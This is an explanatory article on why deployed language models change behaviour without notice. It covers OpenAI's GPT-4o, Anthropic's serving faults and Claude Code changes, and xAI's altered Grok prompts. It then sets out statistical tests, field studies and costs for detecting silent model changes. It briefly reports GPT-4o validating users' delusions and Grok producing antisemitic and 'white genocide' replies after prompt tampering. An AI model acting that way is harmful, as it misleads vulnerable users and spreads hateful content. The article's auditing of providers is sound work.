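Losing GPT-4o upset some of its users. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Abruptly replacing a model can distress such people even if the new one is safer for them, but keeping the old one available prolongs their attachment to a model that was more likely to validate delusions. A long notice period and a choice of personalities would reduce the shock but would not resolve this conflict.

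The reaction also affected what OpenAI did next. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. Daily return visits had been one of the measures that favoured the sycophantic update in April.

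## Changes in behaviour without retraining

The April 2025 update gave GPT-4o new weights. In other well-known cases, companies traced a change in behaviour to something other than new weights. Anthropic had two such episodes, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and xAI had three in 2025 with its chatbot Grok.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic offers its Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. It runs them on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults.

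| Fault | Models | Dates | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| TPU servers produced corrupted text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) | None |
| The server lost the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | None |

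The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers accidentally sent many more short requests to them. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

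About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouting was rare for customers who used Sonnet 4 through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If 1,000 users each sent 20 messages and 0.8% of the messages were misrouted, there would be 160 bad answers. If each message were misrouted independently, about 150 users would get a bad answer, usually just one, and few would notice. If every user stayed on the same server, eight users would get 20 bad answers each and the other 992 would get none. Anthropic's routing fell between these extremes.

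The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. A feature meant to speed up text generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English prompts had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) calculated from Anthropic's notice that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours.

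The third fault affected how the server chose the next token. Claude's servers rank the possible tokens by probability and draw only from the top ones, stopping where their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. This prevents the model from producing nonsense. Each model is spread over dozens of chips, so a full ranking requires comparing probabilities held on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate ranking that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

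In a hypothetical case, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6%, and other tokens the remaining 4%. If the ranking loses "Paris", the server has to choose from the other 10%. The user can't get the right answer, even though the weights still favour it, and will see "Lyon" about 60% of the time.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that TPU servers sometimes lost the most likely token at a temperature of 0. They later found that a mismatch in numerical precision could cause this. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits, so two steps could rank different tokens first. In late August the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they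 no longer needed it, which exposed the faulty ranking.

### Why Anthropic found them late

Anthropic saw complaints in early August but couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating late in the month and deployed the main fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks. Engineers also tried the system themselves and released the change to a small group first. None of these steps revealed the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still answer a benchmark question correctly when running on a faulty server. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

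The first fault affected so small a share of requests that it would have been hard to see in any average. If the correct server answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly and the wrong server answers 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall score by 0.16 points. Chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by about 1.3 points. At the 16% peak, the loss would have been 3.2 points, but a benchmark could have detected it only if its questions went through the same routing as customers' requests at about that time. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

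Privacy rules also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic also lacked a good way to match complaints to recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

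Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His criticism is fair for the ranking code, because a test could compare its output with an exact ranking. But a unit test might still have missed the bug, because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

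### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code gives a Claude model instructions, tools and a record of its earlier work, so the model can edit software over many steps. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | In effect | Models | Who could be affected |
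|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users of these models |

Anthropic did not publish what percentage of traffic was affected. The changes also reached two related products, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. A researcher testing Opus 4.6 through the API in March would therefore have missed the real problems that Claude Code users were reporting with the same model.

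**Reasoning effort.** Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium after its tests showed that this made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It misjudged how much users would mind the loss of capability. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box inside the product, but one user wrote on Hacker News that they had missed it until the quality "nosedived", which cost them perhaps a day of work. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

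**Lost reasoning.** Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but deletes it from the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after that has to wait while the server reprocesses the whole history, which uses up part of their allowance. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave a 900,000-token session as the extreme case, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

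Engineers decided to make returning to an idle session cheaper by removing old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, the program removed it on every later turn too, keeping only the latest block. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The repeated removals also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

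The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later used two of its models to review the original code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

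Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or edits a file. Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

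A loss of that size is easy to miss. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks, two runs of 500 different tasks each will typically differ by about 3 points by chance. Anthropic says that writing at length makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so a test of mostly easy ones might show no loss at all.

### What users measured for themselves

Some users tried to measure the decline in Claude Code. In the most detailed attempt, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Laurenzo found Claude reasoning less deeply and starting to edit code before studying the problem. These symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later identified.

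Cherny had disputed some evidence of this kind in a Hacker News reply, posted as bcherny, to a finding that the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% in late February. Cherny explained that a recent update hid the model's reasoning from the interface and from locally stored transcripts, which could make it look as though the model had reasoned less. But Cherny also described a real change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began deciding for itself how long to think. The February fall came before all three changes in Anthropic's later account, so those changes can't explain it.

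Other figures are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1, a difference too small to indicate a decline. Nolan also cites Dave Kennedy, the head of another security company, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 3%, because Kennedy's team combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work, while Anthropic measured the effect of one instruction on one evaluation.

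### Why overlapping faults look like random complaints

When a single fault affects everybody, people report the same symptom from the same date, so the pattern is recognisable. Anthropic's faults overlapped, and each affected different people in a different way.

On 27 August 2025, an Opus 4.1 user might have seen Thai characters, a Haiku 3.5 user might have got strangely chosen words, and a Sonnet 4 user might have had a whole conversation on the wrong server. Most customers using Claude through Google would have noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 returned to normal on 28 August, but on 29 August Sonnet 4 got worse for many more people. Taken together, the complaints would have shown no common symptom, model or starting date, and some users would have insisted that Claude was fine.

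The Claude Code changes had a similar effect. One user's trouble began on 4 March, while another's began only after a long lunch break in April. Anthropic raised the default effort again on 7 April, but people whose sessions had lost their reasoning continued to have problems until that bug was fixed on 10 April. Anthropic then added the length limit on 16 April. To both the company and its users, these separate changes looked like one vague decline that persisted despite fixes.

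Complaints about a real fault look much like ordinary grumbling. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged unchanged models more harshly over time, and in August 2024 Anthropic received similar complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company replied that it had found no widespread problems and had changed neither the model nor the software that ran it, according to a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). A company is more likely to find a real fault by sorting complaints by model, platform, feature and date than by counting them. For example, a spike in complaints from Sonnet 4 users on one platform points to a cause, even if the total number of complaints hardly changes.

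### Grok's altered instructions

The Grok incidents were much easier to notice. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could see it because xAI left the prompt visible. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

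On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one person had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company had promised stricter reviews, a round-the-clock monitoring team and publication of its prompts.

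These measures did not prevent a third incident less than two months later. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that it had updated code that prepared Grok's input at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. Publishing the main prompt would not necessarily have exposed these instructions, since other code had added them.

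xAI published neither the share of replies affected nor an account of its testing. In February and May, the immediate failure was that someone could change the prompt without effective review, so any tests may never have run. The company has not explained why its checks missed the July update.

Outsiders noticed Grok's May and July incidents within a day, whereas Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month. Grok's replies were public and shocking, so one screenshot was enough to show that something had gone wrong. A slightly worse answer in a private programming session is harder to notice.

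The evidence that the weights played no part is weaker for Grok than for Claude. xAI's apology, quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the July fault "independent of the underlying language model". But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). These explanations could both be partly right, because old instructions can bring out a tendency that a model acquired in training. In April tests cited by The Decoder, Grok had also stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Something other than the prompt must then have changed those answers, and a published prompt can't show what it was.

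### Did Anthropic weaken Claude to save money?

Many users suspected that these declines were deliberate. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* noted speculation in 2025 that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly swapped its models. In April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* described a common theory that the company had "nerfed" Claude to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a more capable model.

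Anthropic has repeatedly denied this. In a 2025 postmortem quoted by Willison, it wrote that "we never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in 2026 it wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models.

The 2025 faults support Anthropic's denial. One fault put Thai characters in English answers, which saved no money, and Anthropic traced each fault to a particular technical change. It also replaced the approximate ranking with an exact one, even though this made the service slightly less efficient. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself, but the account is detailed and embarrassing to the company, and users had seen some of the symptoms themselves.

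The 2026 case is less clear. Anthropic was short of computing power, and told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It deliberately accepted slightly worse results when it lowered the reasoning effort. The company's later account emphasised long waits, but Fortune (2026) reports that Cherny had first explained the change as a response to complaints that Claude used too many tokens. Writing as bcherny, Cherny called the new setting a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve". Users also wanted quicker answers and lower token use, so their interests partly coincided with Anthropic's.

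The API was unaffected, but that doesn't settle the question. API customers pay for every token, so longer reasoning brings in more revenue. Many Claude Code users pay a fixed monthly price, so longer reasoning mainly adds to Anthropic's costs. A company trying to save computing power would have good reason to start with fixed-price users.

Five of the six Anthropic faults involved measures meant to make Claude faster or cheaper to run: the TPU optimisation, the approximate ranking, the lower effort, the removal of old reasoning and the length limit. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk in an August 2025 notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), which said that it often made changes to improve efficiency and throughput, always intending to keep the same quality.

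Users were right that Claude had got worse, and partly right about why. Anthropic's efficiency work repeatedly damaged quality, once through a trade-off that the company had measured and announced, and otherwise by accident. There is no good evidence that Anthropic secretly decided to serve a weaker model, but its handling of the complaints made users more suspicious. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit".

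Other providers could still do what Anthropic denies doing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, warn that a company could serve a quantised model to cut costs without telling users. They cite Anthropic's 2025 faults and the three Grok cases, but none of these incidents was proven to be an attempt to save money. A provider's denial is hard to check from its own postmortem, but outsiders can measure whether answers differ between quiet and busy hours, or change without an announcement.

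## Statistical tests for whether a model has changed

An outsider who suspects that a provider has changed a model can't inspect its weights, but can compare answers collected before and after the suspected date. A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the two sets must differ by more than this variation to indicate a change. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test.

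Suppose someone asks a model to choose red or blue 100 times in March and 100 times in June. It chooses red 60 times in March and 40 times in June. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. If that is true, randomly splitting the 200 answers into two groups of 100 should often produce a gap at least as large. A permutation test repeats this split thousands of times. Here, about 0.7% of the splits would produce a gap of 20 or more. This share is the p-value, and the tester reports a change if it falls below a level chosen in advance, often 5%.

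A test at the 5% significance level falsely detects a change in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. Collecting more answers raises the power but costs more.

The tester also needs the March answers as a baseline. They can't collect these answers after the provider replaces a closed model, but they can still run the original version of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

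### Comparing whole answers

Counting works for red and blue, but two samples of longer text may not contain a single identical answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore measured how similar the answers were. Their simplest measure, the Hamming kernel, takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where y_i = y′_i

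A quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the model has not changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero on average. Suppose two old answers match at 20 positions on average, two new ones at 22, and an old and a new one at 15. The MMD is then 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12, and a permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large.

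The Hamming kernel had more power than the four alternatives the researchers tried, including one that compared every shared string of tokens, even though one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later token. They used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and about ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. The median power was 77.4% on models that had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical signature). Power was much lower when the only difference was a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

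In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's open-weight Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The tests used a 1% significance level, so chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average.

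By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also varied less than those from Meta's weights. In one published example, the prompt broke off in the middle of a book's title. All three Perplexity answers gave the same publisher and year, while the answers from Meta's weights differed. A provider could reduce variation by lowering the temperature without changing the weights, although the researchers had requested a temperature of 1.

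Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks and Together AI, disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. All of Together's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, and states that the company learned nothing about the study before publication. The code and a large set of the answers are public, so others can check the result.

The same test can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Someone who had saved a few hundred answers from chatgpt-4o-latest in early April 2025 could later have used it to check whether the model behind the alias had changed. Gao and colleagues' most expensive audit cost $0.93.

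### Comparing features of the text

An MMD shows that answers have changed, but gives no description of the change. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measured features that people can interpret, such as word count, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. If F(x) is the share of texts whose value is x or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

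D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

One of their features was perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. When they compared OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, D was 0.365, which means that the share of texts at or below some level of perplexity differed by 36.5 percentage points between the two models.

Testing many features creates more opportunities for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the level by the number of tests, so a tester who checks ten features at an overall level of 5% needs a p-value below 0.5% on at least one of them. Fisher's method instead combines the p-values of k independent tests into one number:

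X = −2 × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_k)

Fisher's method combines the p-values from k features into one statistic, X = −2 Σ ln(pᵢ), which the tester compares with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three features with p-values of 8% each would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but Fisher's method gives them a combined p-value of about 2%. This combined value is valid only if the features are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same texts.

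The method also needs a lot of text. Dima and colleagues compared sets of 8,800 to 22,000 generated reviews, news stories and tweets. With 22,000 texts in each set, the perplexity test could detect a difference between sets with 1% and 5% of their texts from the newer model, but not between sets with 0% and 1%. Most of the models they compared were also very different, with sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence that the method would catch a subtle update to a single model.

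### Shorter answers

Later text-only tests cut the cost by asking for only a few tokens at a time. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculate the energy distance, which resembles the MMD but uses distances instead of similarities:

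E = 2 × average ‖old − new‖ − average ‖old − old′‖ − average ‖new − new′‖

The researchers tried the test on models they hosted themselves, checking every hour. Each time they changed the model family, version, serving software or numerical precision, the next check detected the change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, much as in the red and blue example, because models differ in which options they pick most often. The test needs only 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total for the models they priced. They designed it to catch resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, and it usually detected the substitution across 240 pairings of 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and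 Claude Sonnet 5.5. A small update to one model would be harder to detect than a substitution.

### Tracking log probabilities

If an API returns logprobs, each answer carries much more information. In logprob tracking, the method Chauvin and colleagues devised, the tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logprobs of the most likely candidates, usually between 5 and 20 of them. After repeating this many times at two dates, the tester averages each token's logprob at each date. The statistic is the average absolute difference over all n tokens that appeared:

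S = (1/n) × Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|

A token missing from one of the lists gets that list's lowest logprob, because its true logprob can't be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before an update and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.7 after it. The mean absolute change, S, is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.17. The most likely token's probability falls from 61% to 55%. A tester who could see only the chosen tokens would need more than 1,000 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. With logprobs, a few requests may be enough if the values vary by much less than 0.1 between identical requests.

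Fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter weights throughout the model, which slightly shifts the answer to almost any prompt. A prompt consisting only of the letter "x" can therefore reveal a change unrelated to it. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark. They took five open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. Some changes were as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Each method is scored by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher statistic to a changed model than to an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

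| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark subset | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text of 25 longer answers | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Logprob tracking is clearly far cheaper than the algebra questions, but it may not be more accurate, because their intervals overlap. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt every hour. Each test in the comparison used ten answers per prompt from each version, so at that rate, collecting the new answers would take ten hours after a change.

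Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a monitoring project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Model Equality Testing did worse here than its 77.4% power might suggest, partly because many of TinyChange's alterations are much smaller than those Gao and colleagues studied. It reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half of a model's weights had been removed. The algebra questions reached that level with a sixteenth removed, and logprob tracking with about a thousandth or less. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. After one training step, LoRA had changed one of the models about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

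### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. For these, Chauvin and colleagues later developed B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next.

If only two tokens are possible and the logit of one exceeds the other's by d, the formula for turning logits into probabilities reduces to

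P(leading token) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

where T is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, d is 0 and each has a 50% chance at any temperature above 0. Suppose an update moves the gap from 0 to 0.05.

| Temperature | Before the update (d = 0) | After the update (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | About 51% |
| 0.01 | 50% | About 99% |

Detecting the change at a temperature of 1 would take thousands of answers, but at 0.01 a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

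A low temperature helps detect a change only when the leading tokens are nearly tied. With two tokens, each answer gives p(1 − p) / T² of information about the gap between their logits, where p is the leading token's probability and T is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 raises this from 0.25 to 2,500. If the gap is 1, the same reduction lowers it from about 0.2 to practically zero, because the model picks the leading token practically every time, both before and after a small change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that low temperatures have the same opposite effects on tied and untied tokens when there are more than two.

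Rounding and slight fluctuations in the logits between requests make near ties behave like exact ties, which in theory should never happen because logits can take any value. B3IT finds these near ties by sending very short prompts three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three attempts reveal the tie 75% of the time.

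To check for a change, the tester sends the border inputs again. The simplest rule reports a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. With few answers, this rule gives many false alarms. The chance that n answers to an unchanged two-way tie all show the same token is

2 × (1/2)^n

The chance of a false alarm on one border input is 25% with three answers and 0.2% with ten. A tester who used five border inputs and three answers to each would get at least one false alarm in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured how much the proportions of answers had changed on each prompt and averaged this over the prompts.

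On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with full hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing run at a temperature of 0, scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

B3IT depends on finding border inputs in commercial services, so the researchers searched for them on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, and including endpoints where the model had to reason before answering, the figure was 78%. They excluded expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the leading companies' largest models. Border inputs also rarely carry over from one model to another, so the tester has to search again after each major change.

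Before that search, Chauvin and colleagues had monitored 53 other endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If a prompt that had produced two tokens equally often starts producing only one of them, the distance is exactly 0.5, so the rule would miss many small changes. They still found eight changes. According to its public changelog, the hosting company Together AI caused one of them on 29 January 2026 by redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters.

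### Four months of hourly checks

In the largest field study, which used logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The endpoints joined and left the study at different times, so the researchers added up how long they had watched each one, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years.

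| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
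| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. This is partly because they made up most of the sample, but the rates also differ. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which mostly host models released by other companies, had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

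An open-weight model's behaviour can change even though its published weights never do, because the company hosting it can alter the precision, software or hardware. Several companies may also serve the same model in different ways. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found a change in nearly every check of one Kimi K2 model on DeepInfra, but none when the same model ran on the servers of Moonshot, the company that made it.

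The changes to closed models included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in any model that OpenAI served itself.

### Why the threshold was so strict

Testing an endpoint every hour means 8,760 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, an endpoint that never changed would produce about 438 false alarms a year, and 189 such endpoints would produce over 80,000. With that many false alarms, real changes would be impossible to find.

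Chauvin and colleagues therefore set a much stricter rule. Every hour they calculated S from two adjacent sets of 24 responses, normally one day's responses and the next day's. They reported a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0. Comparing S with the endpoint's own history prevents constant alarms from endpoints that always fluctuate.

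This rule makes the field study far less sensitive than the TinyChange results suggest. An S of 1.0 means the logprobs of the listed tokens moved by 1 on average, so a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The example above, with an S of 0.17, would fall far below that threshold. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the 37 suspected changes were all much larger, and the study may have missed many smaller ones.

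Sequential tests offer a less drastic solution. They accumulate evidence from one check to the next while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Leshin and colleagues use e-values for this. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. In a properly constructed sequence, the chance that the accumulated evidence ever reaches 20 without a real change is at most 1 in 20. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of monitoring an AI grader for drift on two datasets. When nothing had changed, a standard test repeated on recent data gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, while a sequential test did so in about 3%.

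### What OpenAI's zero rules out

If changes occur independently at a rate of r per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is

P(no changes) = exp(−6.9 × r)

At the study's average rate of 0.86 changes a year, the chance of seeing no changes is about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable than average. That chance rises to 5% if the rate is about 0.43 a year. On these assumptions, the result is good evidence against large changes happening more than about once every 28 months per endpoint.

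The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because OpenAI's 19 endpoints probably share software and hardware. The study monitored each of them for about four months on average. If OpenAI made one big change a year that affected all its models at once, a period that short would have roughly a 70% chance of missing it. The zero count is therefore better evidence about changes to individual models than about rare changes to the whole service.

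A test that finds no change doesn't rule out changes too small for the threshold or faults that affect few requests. In 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers, at first affecting 0.8% of requests to one model. A tester sending one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault for a whole day.

The study covered OpenAI's API and not the ChatGPT app, so it gives no information about how often ChatGPT's behaviour changes.

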